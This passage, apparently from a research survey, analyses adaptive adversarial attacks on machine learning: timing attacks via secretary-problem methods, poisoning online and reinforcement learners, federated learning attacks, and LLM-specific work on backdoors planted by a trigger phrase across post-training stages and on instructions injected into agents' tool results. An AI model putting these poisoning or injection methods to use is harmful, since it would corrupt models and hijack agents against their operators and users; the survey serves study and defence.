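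More recent attacks avoid most of these queries. Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that heavy querying is expensive and bound to alert the service provider. Their attacker, one of the participants, trains a substitute for the server's model on labelled images from another source and crafts its inputs against this substitute, without querying the server. In their main tests, with two parties that each held half of the features, the attack succeeded on 89–96% of samples on average, depending on the dataset. When there were 32 other passive parties and the attacker held only about 1.5% of the features, it still succeeded on 85% of samples in one dataset. However, the attacker needs the gradients that the server sends it during training, which a third party who arrives later would not have.

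In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker is again a participant. It trains two disturbances in advance, one for its data and one for its local model, and reuses them on new samples. An attacker could combine either approach with a bandit, using the prepared perturbations for the inner problem and a count of successes for the outer one. The 2025 and 2026 attacks described here do not do this. Liu and Jiang's attacker stays in the same position, and *Breaking Cross-View Associations* also has a single malicious participant, who poisons the training. *Learning to Attack* (2026) places a bandit around an inner search for perturbations, but that bandit tunes the attack objective instead of picking components, and the victim is itself a bandit learner.

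The number of parties also affects how much an attacker has to learn. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, report that few vertical federated systems are in real use and that most commonly they have two parties. An attacker who can corrupt one of two channels has only two patterns to choose from and can try both within a few rounds. Wu and colleagues also used a large collection of public databases to estimate how evenly features would be spread between potential partners. In about two thirds of the pairs, one side had less than half as many columns as the other. Yao and colleagues mostly gave each client an equal share of the features. With unequal shares, feedback would add little if an outside attacker could guess the more valuable channel from what it knows about the companies, as it might.

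Sensor networks seem better suited to this kind of attack. They can have dozens of channels, many of them similar, so an attacker has thousands of corruption patterns to choose from and no obvious way to guess the best one. Yao and colleagues mention such systems as an application, but none of their six datasets comes from one.

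## Choosing when to spend a fixed number of attacks

In the setting Yao and colleagues study, the attacker acts in every round and only has to decide where to attack. An intruder on a sensor network may have to decide when to attack as well. If every altered reading risks an alarm, the intruder has to pick a few readings out of thousands, and can't alter a reading once it has passed. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem. In its main example, the attacker sits between the sensors of a self-driving car and its control system.

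In this threat model, n inputs arrive one at a time, and the attacker may alter at most k of them. It must decide whether to attack each input as it arrives and cannot revise the decision. It has to know n, but it can set n itself by staying active for a limited time, for instance while a car is in a certain place. The method of altering inputs is fixed in advance, so the attacker only chooses which inputs to attack. The value v_i of input i is the loss the target model would have on the altered version. The attacker tries to maximize the total value of its k choices, since a high loss usually means a wrong answer.

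Mladenovic and colleagues give two main reasons for attacking only some inputs. Some defences record past inputs, so each further attack raises the risk of detection, which could make all later attacks useless. Attacking a long stream may also take too much computation, but this reason is weak because their attacker computes an altered version of every input before deciding whether to submit it. Detection is the better reason, although a fixed limit of k attacks models the risk crudely, as if the first k attacks carried none and the next were certain to fail.

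### The secretary problem

With known values and a random order of arrival, this is the k-secretary problem from optimal stopping theory. An employer interviews n candidates in random order, learns each candidate's quality during the interview, and must hire or reject each on the spot. The employer can hire k people and wants the highest total quality. For k = 1, the best strategy for a long list is to reject roughly the first 37% of candidates and then hire the first one who is better than all of them.

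VIRTUAL+, the method of Mladenovic and colleagues, extends this strategy to larger k:

1. The attacker lets the first t inputs pass and keeps a reference list of the k highest values among them.
2. It compares each later input with the lowest value on the list. If the new value is at least as high and some budget remains, it attacks, and the new value replaces the lowest one.
3. It stops after k attacks.

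(The published pseudocode would allow one attack too many, but the proof uses the correct limit.)

For k = 2, the best observation phase is about 38% of the stream, or 4 inputs out of 10. Suppose the ten values are 3, 8, 2, 5, 4, 6, 1, 10, 9 and 7.

| Input | Value | Reference list on arrival | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 3, 8, 2, 5 | being built | Observe |
| 5 | 4 | 8, 5 | Let pass |
| 6 | 6 | 8, 5 | Attack |
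| 7 | 1 | 8, 6 | Let pass |
| 8 | 10 | 8, 6 | Attack |
| 9 | 9 | 10, 8 | Let pass, budget spent |
| 10 | 7 | 10, 8 | Let pass, budget spent |

The attacker collects 16, while the best possible total is 19. An older method, VIRTUAL, attacks only if the value that drops off the list dates from the observation phase. This condition guarantees that the attacker never exceeds its budget. VIRTUAL+ instead stays within budget by counting the attacks. With the same four observations, VIRTUAL would have skipped the 10, because it displaces the 6 from the selection phase, and attacked the 9 instead, for a total of 15.

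Averaged over all orders of ten inputs, a VIRTUAL+ attacker hits each of the two most valuable inputs 47.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. But in about 46% of orders it reaches the end with at least one attack unused, because high early values set a threshold that too few later inputs exceed. It could use the remaining attacks on the last inputs regardless of their value. The experiments probably included a rule like this, since k attacks are counted in every run.

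### The competitive ratio

The standard measure for such methods is the competitive ratio, which compares the attacker's expected total with that of an attacker who knew the whole stream in advance. A method has competitive ratio C if, for every set of values,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\in S}v_i\right]\ge (C-o(1))\sum_{i\in S^*}v_i,$$

where S is the set of inputs it attacks, S* is the set of the k most valuable inputs, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as the stream gets longer. The expectation is over random orders of arrival.

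For k = 2, the ratio follows from a short calculation. Each of the two most valuable inputs beats the reference list whenever it arrives, so the attacker misses it only if it comes during the observation phase or after the budget has run out. Let α be the share of the stream in the observation phase. When a share x has passed, the attacker still has budget with probability (α/x)²(1 + 2 ln(x/α)). The first term covers the case of no attacks so far, and the logarithm covers the case of exactly one. Averaging over the arrival time gives

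$$C_2\ge\max_{\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1}\left(\frac{\alpha}{x}\right)^2\left(1+2\ln\frac{x}{\alpha}\right)dx=\max_{\alpha}\;\alpha\,\bigl(3(1-\alpha)+2\alpha\ln\alpha\bigr),$$

which is largest at α ≈ 0.382, where it equals 0.427. Mladenovic and colleagues derive a similar formula for every k and obtain 0.457 for k = 3 and 0.4769 for k = 4. These figures describe the worst case, in which the k best inputs are almost equally valuable and all others are worthless. If many inputs are nearly as good as the best, the attacker loses much less.

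They describe VIRTUAL+ as the best single-threshold method for all k below 5. That holds for k = 2 and 3, but not for k = 4. Its rival, SINGLE-REF, takes one value from the observation phase and attacks the first k later inputs that exceed it. *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* (Albers and Ladewig, 2019) reports ratios of 0.4119, 0.4449 and 0.4785 for SINGLE-REF at k = 2, 3 and 4. The mistake may come from rounding, since the 2020 version of that paper gives only 0.47 for k = 4.

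More complicated methods do better, for example reaching 0.4920 for k = 2. The loss from deciding on the spot also shrinks as the budget grows. SINGLE-REF reaches 0.75 at k = 100, and Albers and Ladewig cite a method by Kleinberg that guarantees 1 − 5/√k, or 0.95 for 10,000 attacks.

### Estimates from a substitute model

A real attacker would rarely know the target model, so Mladenovic and colleagues also study an attacker that crafts its inputs against a substitute model without querying the target, as Liu and Jiang's does. This attacker uses the substitute's loss as an estimate of each input's value. The estimate requires the input's correct label, which an eavesdropper would have to guess, perhaps from the substitute's prediction.

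Suppose the estimates are independent and each of the truly best k inputs has at least a probability γ of being among the top k by estimate. The competitive ratio then lies between γC and C. For k = 2 and γ = 0.5, the range is 0.21 to 0.43. The guarantee becomes weak with real models. Among 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, only 230 or 324 of the truly best 1,000, depending on the setting, were also in the substitute's top 1,000, compared with 100 expected by chance.

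The experiments altered pictures in two ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the substitute's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps and is usually considered stronger. Besides MNIST, the experiments also used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both collections of photographs. The next table shows the share of 1,000 attacks that fooled the target. "Best possible" is an attacker that picks inputs by their true values.

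| Dataset and method | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

(The table omits PGD on MNIST, where random choice reached 67.9% and the supposed optimum only 49.6%. The two figures can hardly be comparable.)

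With a budget of 10 attacks, VIRTUAL+ raised FGSM's success rate from 64.1% to 80.4% on MNIST, from 60.7% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from about 66% to 96.0% on ImageNet. SINGLE-REF did better on MNIST at that budget, reaching 85.1%. It fell well behind at 1,000 attacks, probably because its best settings are unknown for budgets above 100.

These rates are far better than expected from the guarantee, because an attacker does not need the most valuable inputs to fool a model. On CIFAR-10, the VIRTUAL+ attacker using FGSM attacked only 28.7% of the 1,000 most valuable images, yet its success rate was within 1.3 percentage points of the optimum.

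The table also shows that PGD, the stronger method, beats the simpler FGSM on both photograph collections when the attacker picks pictures at random. When the attacker picks them with VIRTUAL+, FGSM wins by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet. On MNIST, Mladenovic and colleagues found that many PGD attacks with a high loss on the substitute failed on the target, so the substitute's loss predicts success less well for PGD than for FGSM.

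Choosing when to attack also helped against models trained to resist such attacks. On CIFAR-10, random FGSM attacks fooled these robust models only 32.5% of the time, but 1,000 attacks chosen with VIRTUAL+ succeeded 91.7% of the time, a higher rate than against ordinary models. Fewer pictures were vulnerable, but the substitute's loss made them easier to identify. The robust MNIST models were more resistant, with random attacks succeeding 12.7% of the time, though ten well-chosen attacks still succeeded 68.2% of the time. A model's average robustness is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists an attacker who can wait for vulnerable inputs.

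### What the attacker learns

VIRTUAL+ does not use the outcomes of its attacks. It learns what a good opportunity looks like from inputs it has not attacked, whereas Yao and colleagues' attacker learns which channels are weak from its successes and failures. Like a strong adaptive attacker, VIRTUAL+ sees the current input before deciding, but a failed first attack would not change its next decision. An attacker who could also see outcomes might learn to correct the substitute's estimates, which should help most with PGD. Mladenovic and colleagues did not test this.

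A more recent timing attack does rely on feedback. *ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) targets agents built on large language models that call several tools at once and read each result as it arrives. The attacker can delay results but not change them, and tries to steer the agent towards a chosen option. The adaptive version tries different orders and keeps the one that most often produces that option. With four tools there are 24 orders, and the researchers tried each one ten times before testing the best on 30 fresh runs. The adaptive attacker succeeded on a model that a fixed attacker had failed to steer. However, the 240 trial runs did not count against any budget, and the researchers replayed the results in a given order instead of delaying live tools.

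When an attacker gets no feedback, a more sophisticated way of choosing where to attack may not help much. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tests attackers that can try planting a malicious instruction at a limited number of places in an agent's run and learn nothing between attempts. A language model prompted to pick the places had no consistent advantage over a simple ranking based on frequency.

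### When the order is not random

The guarantees for VIRTUAL+ depend on inputs arriving in random order. If the ten values in the example came in ascending order, the attacker would use its budget on the 5 and the 6. In descending order it would never attack, because every value after the fourth would be lower than those on the list. Real sensor data often have such trends. A car's camera pictures may become easier to attack as it gets dark, and an attacker that set its threshold in daylight would use up its budget at dusk.

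Bradac, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem*, point out that one very high value at the start stops the classical method for k = 1 from choosing anything, even if the rest of the stream is in random order. If an opponent controls the whole order, no method does better than picking at random. According to *Random-Order Models* (2020), most current algorithms fail under modest departures from random order.

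A defender could in principle exploit this by sending k decoys early in the stream that look very easy to attack. An attacker using VIRTUAL+ would put them on its reference list and wait for something better. Bradac and colleagues give methods that tolerate such outliers, but when selecting many items, their guarantee excludes the most valuable genuine item and requires a budget that grows with the logarithm of n.

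In some systems, early opportunities to attack are better than later ones. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hid malicious instructions in the data that agents read during long tasks, and found that the instructions worked more often when the agent met them earlier. The tasks averaged about 16 steps, so an attacker who only observed for the first 38% of a task would miss about six steps, when attacks work best.

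The k-secretary model also assumes that every attack uses the same amount of the budget. If the amounts differ, the problem becomes a knapsack problem, and *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive* (2026) shows that no algorithm can then achieve even a ratio of 1/e, about 0.37, in general.

### When one attack changes the next opportunity

Attacks on a controller affect one another, as do attacks on a model in training or on a learner that rarely chooses some of its actions. In the secretary problem, by contrast, hiring one candidate doesn't make the next any better or worse.

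Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, study an attacker who jams the link between a controller and a machine. While the link is jammed, the machine repeats the last command it received. Let V measure how far the machine is from its resting state, with a crash when V reaches a critical level. After N jammed time steps,

$$V\le V_0\,G^{2N}\prod_{j}e^{-\lambda\tau_j},$$

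where V_0 is the starting value, G is greater than 1 and limits the growth per jammed step, λ is the rate at which the controller corrects errors, and τ_j is the length of the j-th unjammed interval. Every gap lets the controller undo some of the damage, so for a given N this bound is highest when all the jamming comes in one block. As an upper bound, it does not prove that a single block always does the most actual damage. For a simulated pendulum, it implies that a crash takes at least 9 jammed steps. In the simulation, a single block needed 30 steps to crash 95% of runs.

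The researchers also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. Against a standard controller, it started jamming at the first step in every run on the pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole, and kept jamming in one unbroken block. On a simulated drone, it typically started one step later. It was the only attacker that crashed every controller on every machine in all runs. A greedy attacker, which jammed only when a one-step forecast showed the machine moving further from rest, failed in 42% of runs against the standard drone controller. It judged each jam by its immediate effect, but some jams only help if others follow. Jamming at regular intervals failed in 97% of runs against the standard pendulum controller.

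An attacker with a fixed number of attacks can account for later effects by including them in the value it assigns to each attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for attacks on teams of cooperating agents. The attacker may start a limited number of attacks, each with several follow-up steps. It predicts how much future reward the team would lose over all those steps and prefers the starting times with the largest predicted loss. These predictions require a model of how the team and its surroundings behave. Earlier timing attacks on reinforcement-learning agents built such models in advance, with full access to the target, so Mladenovic and colleagues excluded these attacks from their comparison.

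## Steering a model while it trains

Attacks also affect one another when the target model learns from a stream of purchases, clicks or messages and updates after every example. Some chat models could work this way too. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested models that adjust their parameters after each user query. They found that these updates raised the success rate of an attack with a preset series of queries by 13 percentage points on average.

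### Poisoning as a control problem

In Zhang and colleagues' control problem, the attacker sees the current model θ_t and the incoming example z_t at step t, and passes an altered example a_t to the learner. The learner computes its next model as θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, a_t). The attacker knows the update rule f and the starting model, but not the distribution the examples come from.

Each step has a running cost with two parts:

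$$g(\theta_t,z_t,a_t)=\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t).$$

The first part measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and the second measures how much the attacker changed the example. The weight λ sets how much the attacker values damage. Depending on the goal, g_nef can be the distance to a target model, the negative of the distance to a good model, or the model's loss on an example the attacker wants it to treat in a specific way.

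The state is the pair (θ_t, z_t), and the attacker looks for the policy φ with the lowest expected discounted total

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,g(\theta_t,z_t,\phi(\theta_t,z_t))\right].$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

### A one-parameter example

Take a learner that tracks the average of a stream with a single number:

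$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta+\eta z.$$

Let the learning rate η be 0.1 and let the clean examples average 0. The attacker wants θ to be 1. It pays 10(θ−1)² for the model that results from each step, plus the square of its change to the example, with γ = 0.99. For such a simple learner the best policy has an exact formula. Let x = 0.9θ + 0.1z be the value θ would take without an attack. The attacker should then pass on

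$$a=z+2.632-2.132\,x.$$

The next table shows this policy over five steps. The last column shows the model under a greedy attacker, which receives the same clean examples but minimises only the cost of the current step. The greedy attacker's change is 0.909(1−x).

| Step | θ before | Clean example | Altered example | Change | θ after | θ after, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 3.03 | 2.53 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
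| 2 | 0.30 | −0.8 | 1.42 | 2.22 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 2.62 | 1.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −0.3 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

The clean example is 0.5 in both the first and fifth steps, but the attacker changes it to 3.03 when θ is 0 and to 1.70 when θ is 0.69. If the operator then restored a backup with θ = 0, the attacker would see this and go back to large changes.

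The planning attacker incurs a high cost at first, and its total cost stays above the greedy attacker's until the fourth step. In the long run, it holds θ near 0.90 with changes of about 0.90 per step, while the greedy attacker gets stuck at 0.5. The greedy attacker ignores the benefit that a change made now still affects the model many steps later.

The planner's advantage here comes mostly from looking ahead and much less from watching the model. The discounted totals below are for the case where every clean example is exactly 0.

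| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 |
| Greedy | 304 |
| Adds 0.909 to every example and never looks at the model | 138 |
| Best policy | 120 |

In this case, an attacker could compute the best sequence of changes in advance and reach 120 without feedback, because nothing unexpected happens. Feedback becomes useful when the clean examples vary. With a standard deviation of 1, the precomputed sequence does about 28% worse per step in the long run than the policy that reacts to θ and z. Feedback would also help an attacker who was unsure of the learning rate or the clean average.

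### Planning, acting and replanning

Real learners rarely allow an exact formula, and the attacker does not know the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues use model predictive control, a method common in the car and oil industries. In each step the attacker does the following:

1. It adds the new example to its record of the stream, which serves as an estimate of the distribution.
2. It draws a possible sequence of future examples from this record, for instance the next 100.
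3. It searches for the altered examples that would give the lowest total cost over that sequence.
4. It passes on the first of these, discards the rest of the plan and starts again when the next example arrives.

A plan made this way is a fixed list, so the attacker can react to the learner only by replanning. The attacker must solve a new optimisation problem for every example and know the formula for the learner's updates.

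The second version trains a policy in advance with reinforcement learning. One neural network, the actor, picks the altered example for a given state, and another, the critic, estimates the total future cost. Training uses the critic's estimates to determine which way to adjust the actor's choices. The attacker doesn't need a formula for f but must be able to run the learner, or a copy of it, many times. Once trained, the actor responds to each new state almost immediately.

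Zhang and colleagues also bound how much the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution. Suppose the stream has N distinct possible examples and the attacker has seen n. If it plans perfectly using its record, then with probability at least 1−δ its discounted cost exceeds that of an attacker who knows the distribution by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,g_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2^{N+1}}{\delta}},$$

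where g_max is the highest possible running cost. The bound shrinks as n^{−1/2}, so four times as many observations halve it. Its actual size is less informative. At γ = 0.99, no policy can cost more than 100 g_max in total. With 1,000 distinct examples and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below that trivial limit only after nearly 14 million observations. The attacker in the experiments had 1,000 before it began.

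#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the learner sorted numbers into two clusters with true centres at −1 and 1. Its estimates of the centres started at −2 and 2, and the attacker's goal was to move them to −3 and 3. The comparison included a clairvoyant attacker, which had access to all 500 examples in advance.

| Attacker | Discounted total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
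| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Replanning | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

Replanning achieved 99.6% of the clairvoyant attacker's cost reduction, so knowing future examples in advance helped very little here. This makes sense if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, because their average effect over 100 steps is fairly predictable. A stream with trends or sudden shifts would be a harder test of replanning.

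The other experiments used real data, with five datasets for logistic regression and five for clustering. Replanning matched the clairvoyant attacker on the seven tasks where it looked 80 steps ahead. On the other three, the policy from reinforcement learning did better than replanning, which could look only 20 steps ahead because Zhang and colleagues limited its computing time to 24 hours for 300 steps. Even within that limit, replanning could take almost five minutes per example on the desktop processor they used, so this version would have been too slow for a busy shop.

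The greedy attacker did little better than no attack on all ten tasks. For logistic regression, though, the published running cost depends on the current model, which altering the current example cannot affect. An attacker that minimised this cost as published would leave every example unchanged. The comparison therefore shows only that attackers need to look ahead, not how far.

### When a greedy attacker is good enough

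Looking one update ahead can be enough if the attacker gives the expected damage the right weight. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies an attacker that alters only the labels in a data stream. A "teacher" model supplies the clean labels, and a "student" model learns from the stream. The attacker has its own target model and can move each label part of the way from the teacher's answer to the target's. The greedy version of the attack weighs the penalty for the current change against the expected damage after the next update, multiplied by a weight γ̃. The attacker finds γ̃ by simulating the learner on past data.

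For a linear student with D inputs, learning rate η and very large batches, the student's weights follow the same equation as the one-parameter learner, with η/D in place of η. Margiotta and colleagues show that a greedy attacker with γ̃ = D/η reaches the best possible long-run state. The student takes roughly D/η steps to forget a change, so this value of γ̃ makes up for the later steps that the greedy attacker does not consider.

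In the one-parameter example the corresponding weight is 1/0.1 = 10. With that weight the greedy attacker settles at θ = 0.909 rather than 0.5, and its total cost falls from 304 to 129, close to the best policy's 120. Most of the remaining difference comes from the first example, which the greedy attacker changes by 5 although about 2.6 would be best. An attacker with little time would do better to plan ahead. Margiotta and colleagues assume that the long run dominates the total cost, and their attacks begin only after the student has finished learning from clean data.

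Let C be the cost of changing labels relative to the damage. With large batches, the student ends up a fraction

$$d=\frac{1}{1+C}$$

of the way from the teacher to the target. If the target gives the opposite of every correct label, a student halfway between them has no preference either way. At C slightly above 1 the student therefore still classifies everything correctly, and at C slightly below 1 it gets everything wrong. (The published formula for accuracy has these two cases reversed, but the text and plots have them right.) An operator who watched only the accuracy could miss the attack until shortly before the collapse. With small batches the student's weights fluctuate, and the change is more gradual.

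Small batches also help the attacker. If it applies one common setting to all labels in a batch of P examples, the greedy attack moves the average student by

$$d=\frac{1}{1+\frac{P}{P+2}\,C}.$$

At C = 1 this gives 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of 10 and 0.5 for very large batches. With single examples, the attacker can make large changes where the input gives it the most influence and small changes to the rest. It must see the current example before acting to do this, so only a strong adaptive attacker gets this gain. An attacker that can set each label separately keeps 0.75 at any batch size.

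The attack is much weaker when the attacker controls only part of each batch. If the attacker controls a share ρ of a large batch and does not adjust for the clean labels in the rest, C effectively becomes C/ρ. With C = 1, such an attacker who controls 10% of the labels moves the student only 9% of the way to the target.

In simulations with single examples, the greedy attacker did only slightly worse on average than the clairvoyant one against a linear student and a simple nonlinear one. Constant changes did worst. Margiotta and colleagues could not compute the clairvoyant attack for a two-layer network, so it is unknown how close the greedy attack came to the optimum there. Experiments with handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs showed the same sudden loss of accuracy, including in larger image models where only the last layer was still being trained. These attacks all changed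 labels. Changing the inputs, which Zhang and colleagues studied, gives the attacker many more options in each step, and a weighted greedy attack may not do as well there.

### A hard limit on altered examples

A soft penalty that grows with the square of each change encourages the attacker to spread its effort over many examples. A hard limit of K altered examples encourages it to concentrate its effort on a few, because making an alteration larger doesn't use up any more of the limit. The attacker then mainly has to decide where in the stream to make its K alterations.

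*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this question for linear classifiers that update after each example. The attacker may replace up to K examples with any others inside a permitted range. In the semi-online setting, only the final model matters, as when a company trains on a stream once and then deploys the result. In the fully-online setting, the attacker wants to harm the model at every step, as with a tool that predicts share prices while it learns.

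The streams in the experiments had 400 examples, and there are about 10^55 ways to choose 40 of them. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore tested three shortcuts:

- The incremental attack repeatedly finds the example whose alteration would help most and changes it slightly, until it has altered K examples.
- The interval attack alters K consecutive examples and tries different starting points.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block at the start of the stream and spreads the rest of its budget evenly over what follows.

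Incremental and interval attacks generally worked best when only the final model counted, while teach-and-reinforce generally worked best when the model at every step counted. All three outperformed attacks that ignored the order of the data, except on a simple artificial dataset. The incremental and interval attacks altered data at different points in the sequence, depending on the goal and how quickly the learning rate fell.

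| Learning rate | Only the final model counts | Every model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Mostly start |
| Falls as 1/√t | End | Mostly start |
| Falls as 1/t | Start | Start |

("Mostly start" covers some image datasets on which the incremental attack spread its alterations more widely.)

In the one-parameter learner, for example, raising the last example by 1 raises the final θ by 0.1. Making the same change 20 steps earlier raises it by only 0.012, because later examples dilute the effect. An attacker who cares only about the final model should therefore wait. If every model counts, the attacker should consider the sum of the effects on all later models. This sum is 0.1 for the last example but about 0.99 for any example at least 43 steps before the end, so the attacker should act early, though exactly how early makes little difference. When the learning rate falls as 1/t,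 the learning rate for the 400th example is 1/400 of that for the first, so late alterations can barely move the model.

This last type of learner was the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that models are at risk when they depend heavily on a few examples. They recommend averaging the models from the second half of the stream, but they did not test this.

Their attacker knows the entire stream and the learner's starting point, so it can compute every alteration before the first example arrives. It exploits the order of the data without using feedback. An attacker with a hard limit and no knowledge of future examples would have to decide whether to alter each example as it arrived, as in the secretary problem, but the value of each alteration would also depend on the earlier ones.

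For large language models, the position of poisoned data seems to matter less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 250 poisoned documents at random positions were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. In further tests, the frequency of poisoned batches and the number of poisoned samples in each made little difference as long as the total was the same. But further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, so a very early attack could fade.

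*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines which budgets a learner can withstand when it trains on a sequence of tasks and the attacker knows its current model. The budget limits both the number of poisoned tasks and the size of the change to each. If the attacker can poison a constant share of all tasks and shift their average, no method in the large family the paper studies can guarantee convergence to the right answer, even if each change is small. The one-parameter learner has the same weakness. An attacker that adds 1 to every tenth example moves the long-run average of θ by 0.1, and the learner cannot distinguish this from a real change in the data.

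Hu and Duan prove convergence in two other cases. If the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, however severely, the learner can compare consecutive updates and reject the suspicious ones. If the attacker poisons many tasks but the changes are bounded and average out to zero, the learner can reduce its sensitivity to the features under attack. These results concern whether the model eventually recovers, while Bose and colleagues compute guaranteed limits on the damage to learners that update after each example.

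### Reinforcement learners with unknown surroundings

A reinforcement learner produces its own training data by acting, so poisoning changes both the model and the data it will see next. An attacker who does not know how the environment responds to the learner's actions cannot simulate these effects, and so cannot plan 100 steps ahead.

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) propose an attack for this situation in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. The learner trains in K iterations. In each one it acts, records states, actions and rewards, and updates its policy. The attacker can alter these records before the update in at most C iterations, by a total of at most ε in each. This combines Wang and Chaudhuri's limit on the number of attacks with a limit on their size.

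The attacker first looks for the alteration to the current records that would most lower the next policy's expected reward. It estimates this reward with a critic trained on the true records, which the learner never sees in the poisoned iterations. The critic's estimates include later rewards, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still rate highly if it leads somewhere valuable. The attack is still greedy with respect to the learner's training, because it considers only the next policy.

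The attacker then decides whether to use the alteration. It computes the policies the learner would adopt with and without it, and measures the difference. If c attacks have already taken place by iteration k, it attacks when this difference is among the top

$$\frac{C-c}{K-k}$$

of all differences so far. For example, with a budget of 30 attacks in 100 iterations and 10 used after 50, it attacks if the current difference is in the top 40%. The threshold falls if the attacker has been too cautious, so it is unlikely to finish with many attacks left over, as VIRTUAL+ often does. The rule also uses more feedback than VIRTUAL+, because each difference depends on the policy that earlier attacks have helped to shape.

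Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a robot walk. To isolate the value of the timing rule, they also tested the same alterations at random times. The full attack lowered the learner's reward more than this version did in almost all cases. Random alterations at random times often did little and sometimes helped the learner, probably by making it explore more. The attack still worked, but less well, when the attacker could not see the learner's policy and had to imitate it from the records.

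The timing rule assumes that a large change in the policy means a large loss of reward. This seems reasonable for a single update, but a learner may quickly recover from a large early change. Sun and colleagues did not compare their greedy rule with an attacker that plans over several updates, so it is unclear how much less damage the greedy rule does.

### Poisoning a language model in stages

Developers usually train a language model in several stages after its initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. It then learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses them to train a reward model, then trains the language model to score well on it. The data for each stage can come from different outside suppliers.

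Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned more than one of these stages. Their aim was a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning followed by DPO gave these results:

| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in DPO | Attack success rate |
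|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting a budget of 1.5% therefore worked better than using it all in one stage, although the gain over DPO alone was modest. But the percentages refer to different datasets. In fine-tuning, they are percentages of only the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. A different split might work better if the budget were measured in examples or money.

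With PPO, combining the two attacks mattered more. Poisoning only the fine-tuning or only the reward model had almost no effect, while poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the one with 1.7 billion parameters. Adding a clean DPO stage between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it.

Sanderson and colleagues set the share of poison for each stage in advance and chose the poisoned examples at random, so the attacker in these experiments does not react to earlier stages. At most, the attacker plans across stages by using the same phrase in each. In a second scenario, separate attackers use different phrases and don't know about one another. When a prompt contained both phrases, the later attacker's poison dominated.

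An attacker that did react to feedback would have to interpret it carefully. After clean DPO, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, but the fine-tuning poison still made a later attack more effective. The success rate therefore doesn't fully measure the model's state, and an attacker that relied on it might abandon a stage worth poisoning. Zhang and colleagues' attacker avoids this problem because it sees the model's parameters. Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's parameters, but in federated learning the server sends the current model to its clients in every round.

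## Reacting to the shared model in federated learning

In each round of horizontal federated learning, the server selects clients to train the shared model on their own data. Each client returns an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters, and the server combines the updates into the next shared model. A malicious client can therefore examine the effect of earlier attacks before it sends its next update. It sees every parameter of the shared model, but not the other clients' updates or the rule the server uses to combine them.

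Plain averaging includes every update. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of a malicious minority, for example by taking the median of each parameter or discarding updates that lie far from the rest. Krum, one of the best-known rules, keeps only the update that is closest to its neighbours. An attacker facing such a rule has to limit how damaging an update is, because a more damaging update usually looks less normal, and a discarded update does no damage.

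The attackers below control the same clients from start to finish. They change only what those clients send and how they divide their effort between doing damage and looking normal. They do not move from one worker to another or choose new channels for each batch as Yao and colleagues' attacker does.

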